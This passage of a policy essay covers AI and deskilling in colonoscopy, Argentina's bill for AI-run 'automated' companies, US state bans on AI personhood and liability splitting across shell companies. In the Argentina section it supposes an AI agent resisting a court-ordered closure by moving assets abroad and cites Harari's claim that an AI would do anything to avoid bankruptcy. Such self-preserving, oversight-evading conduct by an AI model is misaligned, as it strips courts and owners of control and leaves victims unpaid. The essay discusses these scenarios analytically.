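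A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a withdrawal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The measure was slightly different, namely the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, including an adenoma.)

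| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found that the software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences such as patients' age and reason for examination.

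This does not rule out the Polish result, because the estimate for the experienced doctors is imprecise enough to allow a fall of about five percentage points. Individual results also varied widely. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the removal. Still, the Norwegian trial followed doctors after their institution took an AI system away, whereas the Polish doctors were working in centres that still used one. On this evidence, a hospital that withdrew the software after some months should probably expect a modest loss of skill at worst.

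An office that had used agents for years might fare worse than the doctors in the colonoscopy studies. A doctor using the software still gets practice in every examination, because she moves the camera, watches the screen and decides what to remove. The café owner gets no practice at choosing a wholesaler or paying bills while her agent does both. Neither study included people who had stopped doing the work altogether, which is when removing an agent would be hardest.

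### When trained staff leave

An organisation can also lose a skill because trained people leave, even if nobody forgets anything. In a hypothetical example, an insurer has 100 employees who can process claims by hand. It gives the work to AI agents and stops training replacements. If 15% of the remaining trained staff leave each year, about 44 are left after five years and about 20 after ten, the period in Harari's warning.

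Suppose a new law bans the agents, and the insurer needs 80 trained people to manage without them. If each trained employee can teach one newcomer a year and nobody else leaves, the 44 who remain after five years become 88 within a year. After ten years, only 20 remain, and reaching 80 takes two years. Reversal takes longer the later it begins, but in this example there is no date after which it becomes impossible. The danger is that the last person who can teach the work will leave when no other firm or college still teaches it.

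The insurer could slow the loss of trained people without giving up its agents. If it replaced half of those who left, it would still have about 68 after five years and 46 after ten. But it would have to pay them even in years when the agents worked well, so a firm under competitive pressure might let them go.

The calculation also shows why the timing of a ban matters. If the law took effect overnight, claims would pile up while the newcomers learned. With a transition period, the insurer could keep its agents running during the retraining and hand over the work in stages.

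### Objections to removing agents

Retraining is the easiest answer to fears about dependence, and the Norwegian results offer it some support, since the doctors' performance without AI ended up about where it had started. Training with AI may even improve people's work. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with and without the software, and reported better quality measures in later examinations for those who had trained with it. The study included only six doctors, so individual differences could explain the result. To retrain people, the insurer would also need teachers and somebody to pay them, and anticipatory disinvestment would have reduced the supply of both.

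People would also lose whatever the agents did well. For colonoscopy, the size of that loss is uncertain. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. If that difference held everywhere, a hospital that gave up the software would find adenomas in 12 or 13 fewer patients out of every hundred.

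A much larger dataset suggests a smaller loss. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 procedures and gives detection rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. Most of the additional adenomas were tiny, and AI made no significant difference to the detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw the software would want to know which of these results applied locally, because withdrawal might lead to missed adenomas in about two patients per hundred or in six times as many.

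Loss of skill complicates this choice. If the Polish result is right, doctors may get worse at finding adenomas unaided after a hospital introduces the software. That is a reason not to introduce it, but also a reason to keep it once it is in use, because removing it would leave patients with doctors who had become less skilled. Evidence of dependence therefore strengthens the case for restricting AI early, but also makes it likely that restricting it late would be more harmful.

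Restricting agents is also difficult when rivals do not. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the states whose people had the least influence. They also expect companies to evade restrictions, and to try harder when more money is at stake. They therefore regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps and think success depends on international coordination. *Keep the Future Human* argues, more optimistically, that global limits would require less cooperation than people might think.

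How much business a company would lose to rivals by giving up agents depends on where it competes. The café's main competitor is probably nearby. If a national law required both to employ a human buyer, costs would rise for both and neither would gain an advantage, though coffee might become more expensive. A Norwegian hospital is unlikely to lose many patients to countries that use more AI. A bank that trades with foreign banks is in a weaker position, because its customers can move their money abroad. A government that wanted to reduce dependence on agents could therefore begin with local services, where it would not have to wait for an international agreement.

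## Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

While those proposals would limit what AI agents do, Argentina's government wants to let agents run companies. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the general companies law, in force since 1972. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reported the bill's arrival in the Senate on 1 June. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, designed the bill. Most of it has little to do with AI. It would give owners more freedom to write their company's rules and let them send disputes to arbitration, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval.

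The bill is mainly a test of legal personhood, although the legal person would be the company, not the AI agent. It is also a test of permission to act, because agents could do work that the law now expects people to do.

### The automated company

Article 14 of the official draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines an automated company as a company of any type that conducts its business through "autonomous algorithmic systems or artificial intelligence agents" and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. The company must declare this in its bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. If its AI systems harm third parties, it is liable with its own assets. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the same wording from the bill filed in the Senate.

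Suppose the café's wholesaler dismisses its last employee and leaves its orders, invoices and stock to agents. The company would remain a legal person under article 3, and the agents would not become legal persons. The company would still hold the rights, debts and property, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* points out.

In a Financial Times article in June, President Javier Milei defended a broader idea of companies that AI would manage with little or no human involvement, according to Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. The "non-human corporation" described in The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) does not even need human shareholders. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas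 sin trabajadores* quotes Milei crediting the Dutch East India Company with giving the world limited liability.

Under the draft, an AI agent could not own an automated company. Article 1 requires a company to have one or more persons who commit to contributing to it, and article 10 requires the bylaws to identify each of them as a human being or a legal person. An AI agent is neither. Another company could be the owner, however, and article 24 lets a company with a single member be the single member of another. There might therefore be several companies between a human owner and the agents doing the work.

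It is less clear who could sit on the board. iProfesional reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the text sent to the Senate as allowing AI agents to serve as directors in place of people. The Next Web cites legal commentary that a director who configures or supervises an AI system remains answerable for what it does. Both readings could be right, but the second would do little to help a victim if the company had no human directors.

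### The DAO

The bill also creates a type of company for DAOs, as some American states already have. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, carries out its rules through software on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. Members can hold their shares as digital tokens and vote with them. According to MDZ, a company does not qualify if it uses such technology only for record-keeping or administration.

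The bill requires more people for a DAO than for the other form, even though the DAO sounds more independent of them. Under Article 260, only humans may manage a DAO. According to The Next Web, it also needs a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply. The promoter, the person who sets up the DAO, has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. That liability ends once the DAO is properly registered, so the promoter would not have to pay for harm the software caused years later.

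Under article 265 of the bill, a DAO comes to an end if nobody can ever run its main program again, or if its members permanently lose access to it through no fault of their own. It also ends if someone changes the program so that it no longer identifies the members.

### Milei's reply to Harari

Harari answered Milei in the Financial Times. According to the Buenos Aires Herald, he warned that AI-run companies could gain economic and political influence with no human decision-maker directly responsible for their actions. Unlike an executive who commits a crime, an AI system cannot go to prison, so it might take risks or exploit loopholes that a person would avoid.

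Milei published his response, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente Javier Milei, 2026), on 18 June. He argued that legal personhood gives an organisation a net worth and puts its legal relationships in one place. If AI-run companies are riskier than others, he reasoned, people who deal with them have more need of assets they can claim. He also argued that humans look for loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the collapse of Enron, the American energy company that had hidden its debts. He said the penalties for wrongdoing by human managers would also apply to autonomous companies, which could legally be dissolved or have their assets attached.

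Milei also saw a contradiction in Harari's argument. Harari had written that an AI would treat bankruptcy as a form of death and do everything to avoid it. Milei replied that, if so, an AI would have more to lose than an executive facing prison and would probably obey the law more carefully, though he admitted that "nobody knows for sure".

Milei would rather have a claim on a company's net worth than "no protection at all", but a person cheated by someone else's agent often has some protection already. The café owner is bound by her agent's orders, and if she trades in her own name, the wholesaler can pursue her personal property as well as the café's. If she moves the business into an automated company, the wholesaler can normally reach only what the company owns. Milei's argument is stronger for software that nobody admits to running, because a registered company would at least have a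 name, an address and members on record.

Ordinary companies already offer limited liability, so the café owner could get the same protection today. The main difference is that an automated company would need fewer people, who cost money and may refuse to break the law.

The threat of bankruptcy might deter an agent from breaking the law if it valued its company's survival, but the agent would have the same reason to resist a court that tried to close the company, perhaps by moving assets abroad first. An agent indifferent to closure would be easier to shut down but harder to deter.

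On politics, Milei wrote that he worries more about states, which hold a monopoly of power, than about companies, which must compete. That does not quite answer Harari, since a company without a monopoly can still finance a campaign or lobby against a restriction.

### Dissolving a company and repealing the law

Under article 17 of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional draft, a court could dissolve an automated company with a lawful purpose if its main and continuing business is activity that the criminal law punishes, even without a criminal conviction. A judge would appoint a liquidator to sell the assets and pay the debts. Managers and members would then be liable for any remaining debts, except for members who prove that they acted in good faith.

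Article 17 sets a demanding test. An automated wholesaler that ruined one customer through a software fault would not be running a criminal business, so the article would not apply. The customer would have to sue for damages, and the company could keep trading if it paid them.

If the company could not pay, the customer might try to recover the money from its owners. Article 18 limits what they can lose to the contributions they promised. But article 3 lets a court or arbitrator disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners when someone uses the company to break the law or to frustrate other people's rights. In *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, Pessarini's report for the news agency EFE, Pablo Serdán, a lawyer who specialises in AI, asks how anyone could prove malice or fault when algorithms made the decisions. Article 3 partly answers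 him, because it requires no proof of an intention to defraud. However, the draft directs courts to use this power sparingly, and each ruling affects only the case in question.

Milei's examples all concern closing or punishing a particular company. A country that regretted allowing companies run by AI would have to change the law, but repealing article 14 would accomplish little. The automated wholesaler would still be a legal person under article 3, like any other company. Repeal would only remove its duty to call itself "Automatizada", so customers would know less about it.

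To remove the agents from management, Congress would have to require human directors or staff, which would restrict what the agents are permitted to do. This would be easier in one respect than ending the legal personhood of agents themselves, because the company would keep its property and debts. The new managers would still depend on the agents, because a company without employees has no person who can explain how it works.

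The label might help with enforcement. If automated companies declared themselves honestly, a later government could use the public register to decide which ones to inspect. But a company that wanted to avoid attention might keep one employee with a real daily task and say it did not meet the definition. Article 14 itself sets no penalty for failing to declare.

Regulators could do little until Congress acted. Article 2 would bar public registries and other authorities from issuing rules that restrict what the law allows or add conditions to it. If a registry noticed that automated companies were leaving their customers unpaid, it could not require a human manager or more capital without a new statute.

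### One business, 100 companies

Milei expects AI to make it cheaper to start a business and thinks this could produce many small firms instead of a few dominant ones. But one owner may control a hundred of these firms, which would make them harder to discipline than their size suggests. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines this problem in a paper featured on Legal Theory Blog in November (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). He treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and separate assets, close to what an automated company would have, and asks when people would still have enough reason to prevent harm.

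Zucca notes that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business into many companies, each with little capital. The Argentine draft would make this fairly simple. A founder could sign the documents electronically, use a registry's model bylaws to get the fastest processing, and put every company under a single-member parent.

Suppose a delivery business has $1 million in assets and uses 100 agents, each directing one van. One agent sends a van down a closed road and causes an accident costing $500,000. The amount the victim receives depends on how the owner has divided the business into companies. This example assumes that the assets are split equally among the companies and that no court makes the owner or the other companies pay.

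| | 1 company | 25 companies | 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in each | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Assets of each | $1,000,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Victim receives | $500,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Victim's unpaid loss | $0 | $460,000 | $490,000 |

With 100 companies, the victim recovers 2% of the loss and the owner keeps $990,000. Splitting the business into only 25 companies still leaves 92% of the loss unpaid. This fits Zucca's finding that entities with a few units each keep most of the protection from liability.

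A minimum capital rule would not easily solve this. If the law required $10,000 per company, all 100 would comply. If it required $500,000, the owner would need $50 million to keep the split, but a café owner who wanted one small automated company would also need $500,000.

The split also gives the owner less reason to be careful. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of causing such an accident in any year, so the business can expect about one a year. A safety check that halved that risk would cost $100,000 a year and prevent an average of $250,000 in harm, so it would be worth buying. A single company that began each year with $1 million would have to pay for most of the accidents, so the check would save it roughly $200,000 a year. For the owner of 100 companies, each accident costs only $10,000, so the check would save about $5,000 a year and the owner would have no financial reason to buy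 it.

Zucca is also concerned that many entities run on the same AI model. In the delivery business, a faulty update might make all 100 agents cause accidents in the same week. The harm would total $50 million, but the companies would have only $1 million in assets between them. Merging them back into one company would still leave victims with only 2% of their losses covered.

This kind of failure is also hard to insure. If accidents happen independently, an insurer can charge each company a little over $5,000 a year, collect a little over $500,000, and expect to pay for one accident. After the faulty update, it would owe $50 million at once. Regulators commonly require insurers to hold enough capital to survive 199 years out of 200. If the shared failure had a one in 250 chance each year, an insurer could satisfy the rule without setting aside anything for it, and nobody would gain much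 by making the failure rarer.

Zucca therefore considers holding the model's developer liable. Under current liability rules, the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm from its defects. He compares it to a lender that bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make such lenders keep at least 5% of the risk. In the delivery example, $49 million of the harm remains unpaid after the companies have paid everything they have, and 5% of that is $2.45 million. Zucca argues that a developer would have to bear nearly all of the $49 million to have enough reason to prevent the defect. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, he argues, it should bear the full harm, including the part that the companies can pay.

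He does not conclude that limited liability for AI entities is unworkable. He would add up liability across companies under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to cover that liability. Article 14 does none of this, since it mentions only the automated company's own assets. Article 3 might let a victim recover money from the owner who split the business, but each victim would have to win a separate case first.

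Milei is right that a court could close the company whose agent caused the accident. That would take one van off the road, but the other 99 companies would keep using the same model. To stop the defect from causing more harm, a regulator would need to suspend the model in every company that used it, including those with other owners.

### Kargieman's safeguards

The bill draws on an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, the Argentine chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic. According to Pessarini, Kargieman's proposal includes supervisory bodies, insurance, a committee of jointly liable humans, and a switch to turn the system off if something goes wrong. Maximiliano Firtman, an AI expert, told EFE that the bill does not specify these measures and called it "un delirio", roughly "madness".

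His criticism is accurate for the automated company, since article 14 contains none of the four. It is less accurate for the DAO, which must have human managers and, in some cases, a compliance officer.

The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, a separate bill in the lower house, would restore some of the protection. It would also recognise automated companies and give them limited liability, but would require each to appoint a permanent compliance officer who lives in Argentina. This person would answer for the lawful operation of the AI system and for the company's duties to tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days, managers and members who had tolerated the vacancy would become personally liable for debts that arose during it.

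| Safeguard | Kargieman's proposal | Government bill, article 14 | Lower house bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human liability | Jointly liable committee | None added | One resident compliance officer |
| Insurance | Yes | None | Above a set level of business or risk |
| Off switch | Yes | None | None in its chapter on automated companies |
| Supervision | Supervisory bodies | None added | Auditable records of important automated decisions |

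These safeguards would help in different ways if a country wanted to stop using such companies. Insurance would pay victims, and if the law made cover compulsory, an insurer could force a dangerous company to stop trading by refusing to renew its policy. A human committee would give a court people to summon and give orders to. The switch would stop the agents far faster than a liquidator could, but a wholesaler without employees would stop delivering at the same moment, and its customers would need another supplier. The switch would be harder to use if every supplier relied on the same model.

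Zucca's analysis also makes it easier to see a weakness in the lower house bill. Because the bill exempts smaller businesses from insurance, an owner could avoid the requirement by dividing a large delivery business into companies that each fall below the threshold. Article 6 offers some defence. It requires a group to disclose its whole structure and the person at its head, and under it a parent company can be held liable for using a subsidiary to harm others. To prevent the insurance loophole, the regulations would still have to count the companies as one business when applying the threshold.

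### The debate in the Senate

Sturzenegger defended the government's bill before senators in June, arguing that there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, La Nación). The bill then stalled until August, when the governing party revived the committee debate (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*, 11 August).

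That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that they wanted to change the bill. Automated companies would need to have humans responsible for them, so that people dealing with such a company could always identify someone. iProfesional therefore cautions against assuming that Congress will pass the original version.

How much this would change depends on what "responsible" means in the final text. A named person would make a court order easier to carry out, because a judge could tell that person to switch off the agents or hand over the records. But that person might be unable to pay compensation. If one employee were named for all 100 delivery companies, that employee's savings would cover almost none of the $49 million in unpaid claims. Kargieman's committee would have the same problem unless its members were rich or insured.

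Much of the opposition has little to do with AI. At a committee hearing in August, officials from La Pampa and La Rioja objected that the bill intrudes on the powers of the provinces, which run their own company registries. El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* also reports that several company law specialists supported the bill, while the lawyer Eduardo Favier Dubois called for rejecting it and updating the existing law instead. On 20 August the Corrientes senate passed *Resolución Nº 14*, which asks the province's national senators to revise or remove the articles on registries and does not mention automated companies.

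The government said in early summer that it had the votes to pass the bill, according to MDZ. The bill was still in committee in late September, when Milei, speaking in New York to business audiences and at the United Nations, promised limited liability for AI companies.

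## Laws that refuse AI personhood in advance

Idaho and Utah have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems, and North Dakota has a milder law with a similar effect. No AI system in these states was a legal person when the laws passed. In 2022, a committee asked the sponsor of Idaho's law whether campaigns for nonhuman personhood were causing problems there. She replied that the state had no such campaigns and called her bill "proactive". Argentina's government, by contrast, wants companies run by AI agents to have limited liability.

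### Idaho, North Dakota and Utah

AI was a side issue in Idaho. Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the farming industry brought the subject to Representative Tammy Nichols because it feared that animals might be granted personhood. Her first bill denied personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". This wording could have threatened the legal standing of humans, who are animals, and of companies, which are arguably inanimate objects. Within a week, Nichols replaced the bill with a version that specified nonhuman animals and protected companies. The House passed this version by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5 (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 720*, 2022), and the governor signed it on 31 March 2022.

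An early draft of North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* denied personhood to corporations as well as AI, though a separate clause exempted existing companies. The version that passed is narrower and only defines the word "person".

| State | In force | What the law says about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 1 July 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" |
| North Dakota | April 2023 | The term "person" does "not include" AI |
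| Utah | 1 May 2024 | Governmental entities "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI |

North Dakota's definition of "person" applies wherever the word appears in the state code, unless the context requires another meaning. Liebman points out that the definition does not forbid granting personhood. A later statute could give AI systems rights by naming them.

Utah has the most thorough law, set out in the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024). It applies to "governmental entities", which include courts, local councils, agencies that make rules or decide cases, and the state legislature itself, according to Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026). The law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other legal person, so a Utah court cannot give an AI system even the kind of legal status that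 a company has.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, challenged Utah's law in January 2025, arguing among other things that it violated the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May because it did not think the dispute was one a court could decide. It did not decide whether a legislature may tell judges whom to recognise as a person.

### Bills to stop companies blaming AI

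Sponsors of more recent bills talk less about rivers and farm animals and more about companies that might blame their software. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced Ohio's House Bill 469 in 2025. The bill aims to end "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). "We want the human to be liable for any misconduct," Claggett said in Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*.

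Besides denying AI systems personhood, Ohio's bill would declare them nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, a summary for the legislature (Strohacker, 2025). People ridiculed the marriage ban, but Claggett was concerned that a spouse can hold a power of attorney and make medical or financial decisions. The bill had three committee hearings in October and November 2025 (Ohio Legislature, 2025). It had not become law by April 2026, when Liebman named only Idaho and Utah as states with outright bans.

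Oklahoma's House Bill 3546, which would bar AI from legal personhood, came closer to passing. The House passed it in March 2026, and the last step listed in Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) is from 21 April, when it joined the bills awaiting a floor vote. Its sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he gave the example of a company that blames a self-driving car's software for a crash. He also wanted companies to be held responsible for what their chatbots tell children.

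It apparently went no further. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the state had adopted almost no AI rules, with a law on AI in schools among the few exceptions. Maynard said he would look for ways to bring back some of his ideas, but he can run only eight bills a year.

In September 2026, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill that would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to shield themselves from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Camuel is a Democrat, while the sponsors in Idaho, Utah, Ohio and Oklahoma are Republicans. Liebman traces the Idaho and Utah laws to conservative political and religious beliefs, but the worry that companies will escape blame seems to be shared more widely. Legislators in Washington, South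 Carolina and Missouri have also proposed bans.

### Whether a ban keeps companies liable

If a driverless taxi hits a cyclist in Tulsa, the operator cannot tell her to sue the taxi, because the taxi is not a legal person. That was already true before Maynard filed his bill. Air Canada lost its chatbot case in British Columbia even though no statute on AI personhood applied.

Under a ban on AI personhood, the operator can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the software had no defect or that the cyclist caused the accident. If the cyclist cannot prove fault or a defect, she may receive nothing, even though everyone agrees that the taxi is a tool.

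Rules about who must pay would do more for a person harmed by an AI system than refusing the system personhood. According to Signal Ohio, House Bill 469 would make developers responsible for "any direct or indirect harm" that an AI system causes. That would be a large change in the law even without the bill's provisions on personhood. California took a smaller step in 2025, when it barred the defence that an AI system caused harm autonomously, without deciding the legal status of AI systems.

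A ban does prevent the shield that Chesterman warned about, a legal person that causes harm but owns almost nothing. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) considers two other remedies. A legislature could require each system to carry insurance or hold assets, but nobody yet knows how much harm an AI system might cause, so the required amount could be far too low. Courts could make developers pay if they had misused the system's separate legal status, but judges rarely do this even with ordinary companies. Under a ban, victims do not have to rely on either remedy.

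### What a ban leaves alone

The café owner's purchasing agent could keep working in Boise as before, and its orders would still bind her. Agents can also work inside a company, which keeps its own legal personhood.

Idaho's protection for companies covers only entities that state law recognised "prior to July 1, 2022" (Justia, *Personhood Status*, 2023). An ordinary company registered after that date probably still qualifies, because Idaho recognised that type of entity long before 2022. It is less clear whether a new type, such as Argentina's automated company, would qualify. Linda Halsey argued in the *Idaho Law Review* in 2024 that the state should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies operated through AI.

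Ohio's bill would restrict what AI agents may do as well as their legal status. It would bar AI systems from company boards, and Fox News reports that it would also stop them from managing bank accounts. Depending on how courts read "managing", a café in Columbus might have to stop using an agent to pay its wholesaler, even if no one had claimed that the agent was a person.

Each ban also applies only within its own state. If Nevada made an AI system a legal person, Utah's courts would have to refuse to recognise that status, but the system could still own property and sue in Nevada. This would be a small version of the pressure from abroad that Harari described at Davos. Congress could also override the state bans.

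A state also cannot narrow rights under the federal constitution. In a Florida lawsuit, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks the cleanest route to something like AI personhood is to treat an AI system's words as the speech of the company behind it. The company would then be exercising its own rights, so a law denying rights to its software would not stop it.

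States can also repeal these laws. Idaho's final bill went from introduction to signature in thirty days, and a repeal could move just as fast. Utah's law names the legislature among the bodies that may not grant AI personhood, but an ordinary statute cannot stop a later legislature from repealing it. A more durable ban would require an amendment to the state constitution. Still, repeal requires a public vote in the legislature, whereas without the statute a judge could recognise an AI system as a legal person while deciding a single case.

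A ban on AI personhood may also leave room for other legal protections. During the Utah debate, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to function without making it a person. By the same reasoning, a state might keep its ban and still protect AI systems from certain treatment, much as it protects animals from cruelty.

### Europe's electronic person

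The European Union considered making robots "electronic persons" but dropped the idea before any robot held the status. In February 2017, the European Parliament had asked the Commission to study it as only one of several options.

The experts who signed the 2018 open letter argued that no existing kind of legal person suited a robot. If robots had the status of human beings, they would acquire human rights such as dignity and citizenship. Company status would not suit them either, because a company has people behind it who represent and direct it. The experts also accused the proposal's supporters of overestimating what robots could do.

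In an October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, the European Parliament stated that AI systems did not need legal personality and called for their operators to pay for the harm the systems caused. The Commission followed this approach in its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

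Europe could easily drop the proposed status of "electronic person" because there was no law to repeal and no robot had property or debts to transfer. Its experience therefore supports refusing the status early, but offers little guidance to a country that has already granted it and wants to revoke it.

Withdrawing the directive was a separate decision that brought electronic personhood no closer, but it left victims without the help the Commission had planned. They can use national law and the EU's revised rules on defective products, which cover software, but those who cannot show a defect may still have to prove who was at fault and how the system caused the harm. Europe has kept responsibility with people, as Claggett and Maynard want to do, but has found it much harder to agree on how victims should prove their claims.

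### The case for refusing early

Refusing AI personhood appears to be popular. In a June 2026 poll by Noble Predictive Insights for The Center Square, a news service, 77% of registered American voters wanted AI always treated as a tool under human control. Only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) cites these results without the sample size, but the 66-point gap is far larger than the sampling error of any ordinary poll. The wording is a bigger concern, because "rights or personhood" covers both a right not to suffer and the power to own a company, and some voters might accept one and reject the other.

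People do support some legal rights for nonhumans. Utah's legislators passed a law that refuses legal personhood to lakes, even though they had heard about a survey in which 60% of residents supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake.

Brakel writes for the Future of Life Institute, which opposes AI personhood. He argues that AI systems differ from every earlier candidate for personhood because people can copy them. A company acts only as fast as the people who run it, but somebody could copy one AI system a million times overnight, and the copies would all have nearly the same interests. They could outvote a city if each had a vote, and flood public debate if each had the right to free speech. Brakel expects that, with that right, they would also sue to overturn even modest rules, such as a duty to label AI-generated content.

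The right to sue matters most for reversal. If a legislature grants it to AI systems, they or whoever directs them can challenge in court any later attempt to restrict them. A repeal that would have taken thirty days could then take years.

Brakel distinguishes this "thick" personhood from the "thin" kind that companies have, and his worries about votes and speech apply only to the thick kind. Ehrett's history of American companies gives reason to doubt that a thin status would be safe. At the country's founding, business corporations had only the powers in their charters. Courts gradually gave them more, and in *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court confirmed that they have broad rights of political speech. A legislature that gave AI systems a few rights could not be sure that judges would not add more, and it could not use an ordinary vote to repeal any that judges found in the Constitution.

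In his paper, published by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, Ehrett also explains how courts, which reason by analogy, might extend personhood to AI without legislation. In the 2010s, lawyers asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, arguing that the animals were legal persons and citing their self-awareness, planning and communication. The courts refused, partly because a chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties. Ehrett observes that AI systems already appear to have many of the abilities the lawyers cited, and he expects some jurisdictions to recognise rights for AI eventually.

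If they do, he expects AI companies to escape liability and gain political power, and more people to choose AI partners over human ones. He also fears harsher attitudes towards people with disabilities, presumably because a law that granted personhood on the basis of intelligence would invite comparisons between people. He would prefer to treat AI as a tool and apply the ordinary law on defective products.

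The risk that courts will grant AI personhood looks modest so far. Kalantry found no court that had done so, and American judges have repeatedly told animal-rights lawyers to take their case to a legislature. A ban can still be worthwhile if a mistaken ruling would be hard to undo, since a ban has few drawbacks for a state while no AI system holds property or owes debts.

### Refusing before the facts are known

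Kalantry agrees that AI should not have legal personhood now, but she objects to the reasons legislators gave for denying it. She interviewed Utah's sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, and corresponded with Nichols. She concludes that both treat human genetics as the test of legal personhood, a test that cannot explain why companies are legal persons.

Kalantry prefers a test from the legal scholar Jessica Berg, under which a nonhuman entity can qualify if it has morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, or if its personhood would benefit people and society. Companies qualify because they let people pool their money and can be sued by those they injure. Kalantry thinks today's AI systems meet neither condition. A later system that could suffer could qualify under Berg's test, but a genetic test would exclude it regardless of the evidence.

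Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, raise a more practical objection. The law treats everything as either a person or an object, and they expect this division to work badly for some future systems. People may want to leave money to a companion robot or marry it, and courts may produce strained rulings to deal with an object that behaves so unlike other objects. If some countries recognise such systems as persons and others refuse, conflicts between their laws will multiply.

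A ban would stop a court from recognising the robot as a legal person, but its owner could still try to provide for it. A lawyer might put the money in a trust to pay for the robot's repairs. A human trustee would then hold the money and answer for it, so inheritance seems manageable under a ban. A robot that could suffer would be a harder case, because more than its owner's wishes would be at stake.

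Alexander and colleagues also stress that the law creates companies but merely recognises human beings. A state that refuses company-like status to AI today can still create it later. But if an AI system ever had a claim to recognition like a human being's, that claim would hold despite a statute against AI personhood. The statute would only delay recognition, and the delay would harm the system.

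Refusing AI personhood in advance is easier to defend when it keeps AI systems out of the legal role of companies than when it denies that they could ever have interests. Idaho's and Utah's statutes don't address whether AI systems can feel. Ohio's bill would declare every AI system nonsentient, and its definition of AI is broad enough to include systims that nobody has built yet. A judge who heard strong evidence that such a system could suffer would have to start from a finding legislators made before the system existed.

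## Companies without human members under existing law

Idaho and Utah deny legal personhood to AI systems but not to companies. If an AI agent controlled a company with no human owner or manager, it could use the company's legal personhood to own property, sign contracts and go to court, so it would have little need for its own. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already makes this possible. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, built on Bayern's work and warned that governments would find such companies almost impossible to control.

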